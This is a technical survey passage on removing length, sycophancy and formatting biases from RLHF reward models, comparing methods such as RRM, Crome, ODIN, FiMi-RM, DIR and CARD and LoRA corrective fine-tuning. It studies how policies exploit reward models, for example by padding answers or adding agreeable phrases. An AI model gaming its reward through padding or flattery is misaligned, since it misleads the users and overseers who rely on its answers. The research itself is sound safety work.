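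Liu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model, and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on the benchmark AlpacaEval-2. The length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers after adjusting for length, rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. The unadjusted win rate rose much less, from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average answer became 29% shorter. Most of the improvement therefore came from winning about as often with shorter answers. The ties contributed little, since a version without them reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.73%.

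RRM can still leave a length bias in place. A scorer could give every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 1 plus 0.005 per token. This would satisfy all the added pairs, because on-topic responses always beat off-topic ones and off-topic responses always tie, but the scorer would still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. The original pairs stay in the training set, and their skew pushes the network toward this rule. The shorter answers suggest that the network does not fully learn it, perhaps because ignoring length is simpler than using it only on relevant text.

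The labels also depend on a rejected response being at least an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which may not hold for safety data. If someone asks for help with a crime, a refusal taken from another prompt may be a better answer than the rejected response, but the rule labels the refusal as worse.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Responses borrowed from other prompts differ from the prompt's own responses in almost every way. A more precise approach is to rewrite a response so that only its length or only its content changes. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini for both kinds of rewrite.

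They began with 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. For an example, suppose the preferred answer A to the egg question was "Great question! For a lovely firm yolk, you will generally want to boil your egg for about five minutes or so," and the rejected answer B was "Ten to twelve minutes." The method then works as follows:

- GPT-4o-mini rewrites each answer several times to match the other's length without changing its meaning. A becomes A′, "About five minutes."
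- A reward model compares the rewritten versions with the originals. If its preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, the method treats the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of pairs.
- For those pairs, the reversed comparisons become training data with B as the chosen response and A′ as the rejected one.
- GPT-4o-mini also writes A″, with the length of A but different and supposedly worse content, such as "about one minute or so". Training then marks A as better than A″.

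This gave about 412,000 new pairs. The two responses in each pair have roughly the same length, so counting tokens barely helps the reward model predict which one was chosen. The researchers trained on these pairs with a margin loss, max(0, 0.5 − r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)), which is zero once the chosen response scores at least 0.5 higher than the rejected one.

The labels are now the weak point because the reward model, not a person, compares A′ with B. Its preference once the lengths match becomes the new label, and Kim and colleagues assume that this preference reflects content. If shortening A removed something useful, training will teach the network to undervalue it.

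The check on the rewrites is weak as well. The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether two texts have the same meaning, but they took its training labels from the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini, so every rewrite that was supposed to preserve meaning was labeled as preserving it. The classifier rejected only about 1% of the rewrites. It may catch occasional failures, but probably not mistakes that GPT-4o-mini makes regularly. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer describes a musician's albums, and a rewrite meant to be worse adds a hit single from each of two albums. If that pair went into training, the network learned to score the more informative answer lower.

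To measure length bias, Kim and colleagues used public votes from Chatbot Arena in which a much shorter response had won. An existing reward model ranked 24.9% of these pairs correctly, and a model trained on the new data ranked 50.8% correctly. The new model no longer prefers long answers, but its accuracy on these pairs is only about chance. On RewardBench, both models averaged 48.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that debiasing did not harm general performance, but the existing model was already at about chance on that benchmark, so it had little performance to lose.

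The policies did better than these accuracies would suggest. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with this reward model and another with the existing reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs. The policies' length-controlled win rates against Llama-2-7B-chat were 36% and 37%, compared with 19% for a policy trained with the unmodified reward model. Unadjusted win rates rose by 2 to 4 points even though the answers were about half as long. Short answers alone do not explain these gains, since a policy trained with a different length correction wrote equally short answers and won only 11% of the time. The new reward models must be better in some useful way that the benchmark accuracies did not measure.

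### Can a language model change only one attribute?

Length is hard to isolate because it affects judgements through the amount of information in a response, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found. Adding information also changes quality, so a rewrite meant to change only length has to rely mostly on filler and repetition. In their instructions, Kim and colleagues ask for stock phrases, redundant expressions, and sentences that restate an earlier point. A network trained on such text may learn to penalize padding rather than to ignore length. Something similar could explain the reversed length bias that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models.

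*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how changing the style of an answer can alter its substance, as when a paraphrase drops a qualification, and vice versa, as when a clearer explanation turns out longer. The paper's method, Crome, allows these side effects and tries to cancel them with a second kind of pair.

Crome's rewrites concern only attributes that are supposed to matter, so nobody has to list the unwanted ones. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes relevant to a prompt, such as accuracy or clarity, and makes an answer better or worse in one of them. For instance, it could change "Ten to twelve minutes" in the egg answer to "Two to three minutes", and the reward model would be trained to prefer the original.

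Now suppose that the rewrite makes the egg answer clearer and also adds 20 tokens. The resulting pair rewards length along with clarity. Crome therefore also presents the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", and labels them a tie. Neither is any use there, however clear or long it is. The loss for a tie with a score gap of Δ is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

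The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives credit for tokens as such therefore has a higher loss on every tied pair. Crome also creates ties by putting the original preference pairs under unrelated questions. These ties need no further rewriting, so they can't introduce new side effects.

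The scorer that rewards length only in on-topic responses would also satisfy these ties. The paper's theoretical guarantee does not exclude it in general, because the theorem assumes that changing a relevant attribute leaves the unwanted ones unchanged. That assumption does not hold when making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

The next table shows RewardBench accuracies for reward models that score each response separately, all built on Gemma-2-9B.

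| Category | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26 | 97.21 | 96.28 |
| Chat Hard | 58.85 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
| Safety | 69.30 | 73.13 | 84.05 |
| Reasoning | 91.17 | 94.35 | 95.70 |
| Average | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mainly from Safety, and RRM does better on Chat Hard. Crome beat RRM on Chat Hard in only three of the six combinations of language model and reward model type. These accuracies do not measure length bias separately, so the gains may come more from the additional examples of good and bad content than from removing superficial preferences. In best-of-32 selection, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and the rest were ties.

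The quality of the rewriting model also matters. In the version that reads both responses together, Crome led RRM on RewardBench by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash did the rewriting, but by only 2.6 when the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B did. The second result shows that a weaker rewriter is enough for some gain, though the researchers go further and take it as evidence that the method does not depend on a strong one.

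The best kind of tie depended on the benchmark. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. Another kind was made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, while keeping the rejected answer's style, and labelling the two a tie. These rewritten ties did best on reWordBench, which tests whether accuracy survives changes such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions. Crome did better with every kind of tie than without ties. Imperfect rewrites can therefore still be useful, and may work better than unrelated questions when the aim is robustness to changes in wording.

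### Treating length as an instruction

All these methods try to make length irrelevant, but users sometimes specify a length. A reward model that ignores length will not penalize a 300-word reply to a request for 50 words. Cai and colleagues therefore train the model to connect length with what the prompt asks for. Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), compares the same response under two different prompts.

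Take the correct egg answer, which has 13 words. Training marks it as better under the plain question than under the same question with "Answer in at most five words" added, because it breaks the limit. For the rejected answer, "About five minutes", the added limit is one that it meets, say ten words, and training marks it as better with the limit than without. If x₁ is the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ the prompt with the satisfied one, the loss for these pairs is

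−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻)),

where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The text of the response is identical on both sides, so neither its length nor its style can predict the label on its own. The network has to read the prompt.

This loss compares scores across prompts, unlike the usual one, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes the loss. In DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels, and Cai and colleagues derive their DPO version from a modified objective.

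Both halves of the data are necessary. When trained only on the examples with broken limits, the network learned to lower the score whenever a prompt contained a length instruction, even if the response followed it. Models trained on either half alone correctly ranked responses by compliance with length instructions in 33% to 46% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

To test for length bias, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each held-out pair twice, once making the chosen response the shorter of the two and once making it the longer, so that always picking the longer response would score 50%. Ordinary reward models built on six language models scored between 54% and 61%, and the Rc-BT versions between 70% and 73%. The test assumes that the chosen response was still the better one after rewriting, which can be doubted for the same reasons as with the training rewrites.

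The policies improved too. When the method was applied to DPO, a judge preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's 12 to 22 percentage points more often than with ordinary DPO, depending on the language model. With PPO and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the share of answers the judge preferred rose from 40% to 49%, and the answers were less than half as long.

Most prompts do not mention length, and none of the added pairs indicates how long an answer to them should be. Only the original pairs, which remain in the training set with whatever skew they have, cover those prompts. Even so, when Cai and colleagues rewrote chosen responses at three increasing lengths, the Rc-BT model's scores stayed nearly flat while the ordinary model's rose. Training a model to use length when the prompt mentions it seems to have weakened its tendency to reward length elsewhere, at least in models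 of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest tested.

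## Separating the bias during reward model training

Developers can change the network or the loss instead of the training pairs. Some methods train one part of the model to capture length, then discard that part after training. Others add a penalty that grows as the score depends more on length. Neither approach needs new labels or a language model to rewrite answers, but developers usually have to specify the unwanted attribute in advance.

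### A small model that absorbs the shortcut

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a technique known as a product of experts. They trained two reward models together on Anthropic's preference data: a main expert with 7 billion parameters, and a small one with 560 million whose job was to learn length. Each expert gives its own probability that the chosen response wins, and the method multiplies the two and rescales the result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula this is the same as adding the experts' score gaps, so the loss on a pair is in effect

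−log σ(Δ_main + Δ_small),

where each Δ is an expert's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.

Suppose the small expert has learned that longer answers tend to win, and scores the longer answer in a pair 2 points higher. If the longer answer won, the loss is only 0.13 before the main expert contributes anything, so the pair barely changes the main expert's weights. If the shorter answer won, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the main expert to reward whatever made the shorter answer better.

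This loss has no term for length. To steer the small expert towards length, Shen and colleagues relied on its size, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to the vectors that represent its input words. Small models with high learning rates tend to pick up simple patterns, and the noise obscures what the words mean without changing how many there are. The researchers discarded the small expert before PPO and used only the main one.

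The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. PPO made one policy's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the main expert. Human annotators compared the two resulting policies and gave the one trained with the main expert 57% of the points, counting a tie as half a point. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for one language model and from 0.18 to 0.15 for another.

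The discarded expert probably learned a good deal about quality as well as length. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the main expert's across the model sizes Shen and colleagues tested, reaching 66.7% against 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer would score about 58% on a test set from the same source. Training puts less pressure on the main expert to learn whatever the discarded expert already captures.

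### Two heads on one network

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put length into the loss explicitly. Their reward model has two reward heads that read the same internal vector h. One produces a quality score r_Q = w_Q · h and the other a length score r_L = w_L · h. The training loss is

R + λ_L (C⁺ + C⁻) + λ_O O,

where the λs set the weight of each part (both were 1 in the main experiments) and

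- R = −log σ([r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺)] − [r_Q(y⁻) + r_L(y⁻)]) is the usual ranking loss on the sum of the two scores, so the heads have to explain the annotators' choices jointly;
- C = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. C⁺ covers the chosen responses in the batch and C⁻ the rejected ones;
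- O = |w_Q · w_L| is zero when the weight vectors of the two heads are at right angles, which discourages the heads from reading the same direction in h.

O and the quality head's correlation with length would both be zero if the head's weights were all zero, so the method also normalizes the weight vectors. After reward model training, the method drops the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

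On held-out OpenAssistant pairs, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its rank correlation with length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Preference accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the longer response was the chosen one in 66% of the pairs.

ODIN's results look less favourable when accuracy is split by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter. The ordinary model ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer and 39.3% when it was shorter, compared with 82.4% and 45.4% for ODIN. An unbiased model would still show some gap if longer answers in this data are more often better. But ODIN has a gap of 37 points despite a correlation of zero between reward and length, so the correlation is a poor guide to how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

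One possible reason is that C compares responses to different prompts. When a prompt has long responses, the network can lower the correlation by reducing all their scores equally, which changes neither the ranking loss nor the order of any two responses to the same prompt.

The policies did improve, however. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length, so that a policy could not win just by writing more. With both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, ODIN's best policies beat the best conventional ones at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the conventional runs had a larger computing budget and could also use a length penalty and a cap on extreme scores. Eight students who compared policies with answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. Other groups have since re-tested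 ODIN and built variants such as ALBM, but those comparisons belong with the evidence on agreement with human preferences.

### Fitting the curve before removing it

A Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship. If scores rise with length up to some point and then fall, the correlation can be zero while length still matters a great deal. FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, therefore learns the shape of the relationship first. It works in three stages:

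- Warm-up: the reward model trains on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and picks up whatever length bias the data encourage.
- Fitting: the reward model stays fixed while a tiny network f, with about 6,400 parameters, learns to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. The loss is −|ρ(r, f(length))|, so f can take any shape that correlates with the scores.
- Debiasing: the reward model trains on −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + |ρ(r, f(length))| while f stays fixed. The ranking loss preserves the ability to predict preferences, and the other term penalizes scores that follow the fitted curve. Every eight steps the two networks swap roles, so f can adapt to whatever dependence on length is left.

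The best possible f gives the average score at each length. If the penalty reaches zero even against that f, the average score is the same for short, medium and long answers.

The fitted curve was steep and nearly straight up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases declined slightly for longer answers. A straight-line correction would subtract too little from short answers and too much from long ones. But the curve does not isolate bias, because in a dataset of short dialogues a ten-token answer may often be worse than an eighty-token one, and fitting f does not separate that difference in quality from a preference for length itself.

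The table compares reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give preference accuracy (%). The win rates (%) are length-controlled and measured against the policy before any use of the reward model. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward model's score.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Best-of-8 win rate | Best-of-8 tokens | DPO win rate | DPO tokens |
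|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 | 57.7 | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 | 58.9 | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 | 62.2 | 174 |

FiMi-RM came much closer than the other methods to being equally accurate on both kinds of pairs, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. With Gemma2-9B, the two accuracies were 69.1% and 66.4%, compared with 80.9% and 47.6% for an ordinary model, and the win rates rose by 3.8 points in best-of-8 and 2.1 in DPO. When a policy trained directly on the scores with GRPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and answers became 22% shorter. On a more varied preference dataset with much longer answers, the best-of-8 win rate rose by 4.6 points, but answers became only 2% shorter.

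It is less clear how much of this depends on the curve. Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting f to a straight line, which makes the penalty equivalent to the plain correlation with length. This version's best-of-8 win rate was 71.7%, so roughly three quarters of the gain over the ordinary model came without a curve. A polynomial did worse than no correction. The fitted curve helps show how length bias works, but it adds only about one point over the straight line, in a single comparison. A fitted curve can also correct a finished model's scores without retraining.

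The researchers themselves doubt that zero is the right correlation between length and score, since people often prefer detailed answers.

### Matching whole distributions

Scores can depend on length even when their average does not. If long answers had the same average score as short ones but a wider spread, the highest scores would still go mostly to long answers, and best-of-N would select them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) penalizes any difference between the distributions for long and short answers, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

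MMD compares two sets of scores using a fixed family of smooth functions. It applies each function to both sets and returns the square of the largest difference in average output. A function that increases with the score reveals a difference in averages, and one that is large at both extremes reveals a difference in spread. With a suitable family, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

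Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins by length and minimize

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over all pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no attribute, such as the presence of a phrase, two bins are enough.

This version, which the paper calls unconditional, can penalize a model that doesn't use length. Suppose 60% of the responses in the long bin are chosen and 40% in the short bin are, and a perfect model scores every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0. The average scores are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the penalty is positive. A conditional version avoids this by applying the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses. In both bins, every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, so the penalty is zero.

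The conditional penalty reduced sycophantic phrasing more than the unconditional one in a test by Wang and colleagues. They took 1,727 questions in which the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with a probability of 80% and to the rejected one otherwise, then trained reward models and policies on the result. They then drew 50 responses to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

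Under this measure, a policy that used the phrase 49 times out of 50 would count as free of it. More importantly, the user's suggestion in these training prompts was always correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop a policy from habitually using a phrase, but it doesn't test whether the reward model stops rewarding agreement with users who are wrong.

Stronger penalties also moved shorter answers up the ranking when the researchers trained on ordinary preference data, and the resulting policies won more often at a given length than policies trained with a length penalty. But removing a dependence could reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews, the researchers arranged the training data so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic. For reviews mentioning music, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of this bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but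 the policy's accuracy in judging sentiment fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional penalty left more bias (9.5) but raised accuracy to 88.4%.

### Why independence is not enough

Wang and colleagues want counterfactual invariance, which is stronger than matching distributions. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute would leave every response's score unchanged. Their penalty, however, targets independence, which means that knowing a response's length gives no information about its score.

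In their causal diagram, invariance implies independence. If length has no effect on the score and is unrelated to the content that does, then long and short answers must have the same distribution of scores. Independence is therefore necessary for invariance but, as the researchers acknowledge, not sufficient. Suppose again that the score is quality plus 0.005 per token, and that the longer answers in the training data tend to ramble. Answer A has 100 tokens and a quality of 1.0, and answer B has 300 tokens and a quality of 0, so both score 1.5. If the rest of the data follows the same pattern, scores are independent of length and the penalty is zero. Yet padding A with 200 empty tokens raises its score to 2.5, and a policy can learn to do this during training.

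The example also shows a problem with calling independence necessary. A model that scored quality alone would give A 1.0 and B 0. Its scores would vary with length, so the penalty would push it towards adding the length term. The diagram excludes this case because it has no link between length and quality, but real data usually has one. When longer answers are more complete, the same penalty instead pushes the model to mark down length, which is overcorrection.

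Wang and colleagues chose a statistical penalty because they considered counterfactual pairs, such as a 100-token answer and a 50-token version of it, too hard to obtain. A penalty avoids the side effects of rewriting answers, but it cannot separate an attribute's effect from the effects of whatever is correlated with it.

### Removing information about the attribute

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, compare the two responses within a pair, so shifting all the scores for a prompt cannot satisfy their penalty. Their method, DIR, starts from the goal of maximizing

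I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b).

Here "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which response wins, and b is a label, for example 1 if the chosen response is longer and 0 if it isn't. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones.

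Mutual information is hard to compute for a large network, so DIR replaces each part with a bound. For the wanted information, maximizing the bound turns out to be the same as minimizing the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the unwanted information, a small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the internal vectors of the two responses. The loss becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ · mean over i of [log q(b_i | Δh_i) − mean over j of log q(b_j | Δh_i)],

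where i and j run over the pairs in a batch. The term log q(b_i | Δh_i) is high when the classifier predicts a pair's own label well, and the term it is compared with shows how well the same prediction fits labels taken from the whole batch. If half the labels are 1 and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the bracket comes to about 1.1. If it can only guess, the bracket is zero. In every batch the classifier first updates its predictions, and then the reward model changes its weights to make those predictions worse. The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would increase the unwanted information, so the version here follows its stated aim.

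This penalty is stricter than the goal requires. It removes information about length from h even where the reward head doesn't use it, and a model may need that information to tell whether an answer is complete or exceeds a requested limit.

DIR reduced length bias modestly at its standard setting (λ = 1). Li and colleagues trained on a public dataset of 80,000 pairs in which the chosen response was on average slightly shorter. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, which was the lowest of the methods they compared but still high. DIR's accuracy was 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 47.9% on the hard ones, where the right response is the plainer one. Raising λ to 10 lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons to 74.9% and raised it on the hard ones to 64.4%, narrowing the gap from 41 points to 10. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench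 improved slightly, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped markedly.

The policies improved more than the correlation would suggest. After PPO with DIR, a Llama policy averaged 66.2% on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 62.8% before training and 63.9% with the best alternative reward model. Its answers on another benchmark averaged 679 tokens, down from 754.

### Planted phrases and formats

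For sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right.", the phrase Wang and colleagues used, to responses in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They varied the share of pairs with the phrase (20%, 40% or 80%) and the probability that it was in the chosen response rather than the rejected one (30%, 50% or 70%). When that probability was 70%, a model that relied only on the phrase would be right on 70% of the affected pairs. They tested the models on unmodified pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 70% setting.

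| Training pairs with the phrase | Reward model | Unmodified test pairs | Phrase added to rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| 40% | DIR | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| 80% | DIR | 87.2 | 86.2 |

The ordinary model lost 6.7 points when 80% of training pairs contained the phrase, and DIR lost 1.0. At 40%, even the ordinary model lost less than 2 points, so the planted bias was weak, and DIR already had much of its advantage on unmodified pairs. As in the earlier experiment, the phrase had no connection to whether the user was right. Someone using DIR against real sycophancy would need a label for the more sycophantic response in every pair, because they could not search for a fixed phrase.

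To test format bias, the researchers started with 71,600 pairs and added others in which one response was a copy of the other, formatted in bold or as a list, and was marked as better. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%. That was enough for an ordinary reward model to prefer bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50% for responses with identical content.

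DIR also scored 6.5 to 8.7 points higher than the ordinary model in three of the four RewardBench categories and 5.3 points lower in the fourth. Differences of several points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Another model, trained without the planted pairs, scored 3.7 to 7.6 points lower than the ordinary one, and it is hard to see why removing pairs that contained only false preferences would do harm.

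DIR can handle two attributes at once by using a separate classifier and penalty for each. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, penalizing both length and the phrase gave 84.4% accuracy on the pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response, better than the ordinary model's 82.6% but well below the 88.6% from penalizing the phrase alone. With the phrase in 80% of pairs, penalizing both kept most of the benefit, giving 85.1% accuracy compared with 86.2% from penalizing the phrase alone.

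### Learning which part to discard

Two recent methods try to divide the internal representation itself into a part that matters for the reward and a part that doesn't. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does this without anyone naming the unwanted attribute. It maps h to a causal vector z_c, which is all the reward head can read, and a non-causal vector z_n. The loss is

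L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ KL_n + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv.

L_pref is the ranking loss on scores computed from z_c. KL_c and KL_n keep z_c and z_n close to random noise, which limits how much information each vector can carry. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both vectors, so information left out of z_c has to go into z_n. L_adv is the ranking loss of an additional head that predicts preferences from z_n. That head trains to lower L_adv while the rest of the network trains to raise it, which drives information useful for predicting preferences out of z_n.

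Length helps predict preferences in biased data, so the adversarial term pushes it towards z_c, the part the reward head reads. Only the limit on z_c's information counteracts this. The results are nevertheless better than this would suggest. On mathematics problems, the average score barely changed with answer length, while the other reward models tended to give lower scores to long answers. The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected dialogue responses. When the phrase then appeared at random in the test pairs, accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with training on clean data, compared with drops of 11.4 points for an ordinary model and 4.0 for a method that only limits information.

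CARD, from *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), uses a label for the attribute in its main version. It first trains a network to encode each text as two sets of variables, only one of which is kept for the reward model, and to reconstruct the text from both. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, a KL term that keeps the variables close to a distribution that may depend on the attribute, and a penalty on any statistical dependence between the attribute and the kept set. CARD then trains a reward model on the kept set alone.

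Ng and colleagues prove that this recovers the right variables if, among other things, the text determines all the underlying variables and the attribute has a rich enough influence on the unwanted ones. But they define the right variables as those independent of the attribute. If the attribute is length, the method would discard completeness whenever it varies with length, however much people value it.

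They tested CARD on small language models with the phrase "Yes, you are right." planted in answers, this time including prompts in which the user was wrong. They varied how often the phrase accompanied the correct answer at test time. In the worst case, CARD was 63% accurate, compared with 54% for the MMD penalty, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

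## Fine-tuning a finished reward model, in full or with an adapter

Most of the methods so far apply while a reward model trains on its main preference data. But many developers start with someone else's published reward model and notice a bias only when they test it. Retraining it from scratch would require the original data and a lot of compute, while a short second round of training needs only a few hundred to a few thousand preference pairs.

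The developer picks one bias and measures it, then builds pairs in which the biased response is rejected. To reduce length bias, for example, the chosen response to the egg question could be "Ten to twelve minutes" and the rejected one "For a firm yolk, the time you will generally want to aim for is about five minutes or so." The developer mixes such pairs with ordinary preference pairs, trains for a few passes with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and then measures the bias and the preference accuracy again.

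Mixing in ordinary pairs and keeping the training short matter because the loss on corrective pairs keeps falling after the bias passes zero. In the earlier example, answer A is better than answer B by 0.4 but 200 tokens shorter. On a pair that marks A as better, a reward model that adds 0.005 per token has a loss of 1.04, and one with no length term has a loss of 0.51. Subtracting 0.005 per token lowers the loss to 0.22, and subtracting 0.02 lowers it to 0.01. Training on such pairs alone therefore favors overcorrection. Ordinary pairs pull the model back toward whatever skew they have, so the final bias depends on the mixture, the learning rate and the number of steps.

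### What an adapter changes

The second round can update every weight in the network or only an adapter. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual kind, a weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns these into a change in the layer's output. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions that change can have. B normally starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original scores.

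For a layer with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter trains 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. This saves considerable memory because common training algorithms store two additional numbers for every weight they update.

An adapter is also easy to remove, because switching it off restores the original model exactly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this in a DPO experiment, where one network is the trained policy with its adapter on and the reference policy with it off. A developer can also multiply BA by a factor between 0 and 1 to weaken a correction that went too far. But the score is not a linear function of the weights, so multiplying BA by 0.5 won't necessarily remove half as much bias.

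Neither full fine-tuning nor an adapter confines the change to the targeted bias. Every response passes through the altered layers, and an adapter's rank limits how many directions can change but not which attributes they carry. If length lies along a single direction, rank 1 is enough to reverse its effect. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) gives less forgetting as one reason to train reward models with LoRA, but this is only a tendency and depends on the data and settings. An adapter may also not reach the same result as full fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the two can follow different paths in training even when the adapter could represent the full update. Whether a correction survives later training is covered with the return of removed biases.

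### Corrective pairs for five biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this remedy on the four reward models whose biases they had measured. They trained a rank-16 adapter for each, with three passes over the data and texts of up to 512 tokens.

To build the pairs, the researchers labelled which responses in the models' original training data had each attribute and selected pairs in which neither response had it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the attribute, and the chosen response stayed the same. For structure and jargon, but not the other three biases, the researchers also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from ordinary conversations. They sampled these examples so that the attribute appeared about as often as in the original training data.

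The table gives the size of each dataset and the average change across the four models in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Skew is how often a model scores the version with more of the attribute higher, and miscalibration is how often its ranking differs from the human majority's.

| Attribute | Corrective pairs | Arena examples | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
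| Vagueness | 1,000 | 0 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | 250 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | 0 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | 250 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | 0 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Fine-tuning clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. The models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 22%, close to the human annotators' 20.9%. Fine-tuning worked only partly for length. The models chose the longer version about 45% of the time, down from 60% and closer to the human rate of 33.7%, but their agreement with the human majority on individual pairs barely improved.

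For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. The models had liked lists about as much as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less, so any further reduction moved them away from human preferences. This fits the direction of the changes, and it is what one would expect from pairs in which the attribute always loses. But both intervals include zero, so the rises may be chance. (The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after fine-tuning as independent although both come from the same test pairs.)

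The sycophancy result also depends on using human preferences as the target. The test prompts stated opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose might welcome the lower skew and consider the correction roughly successful, although 500 pairs reduced the skew by only 8 points.

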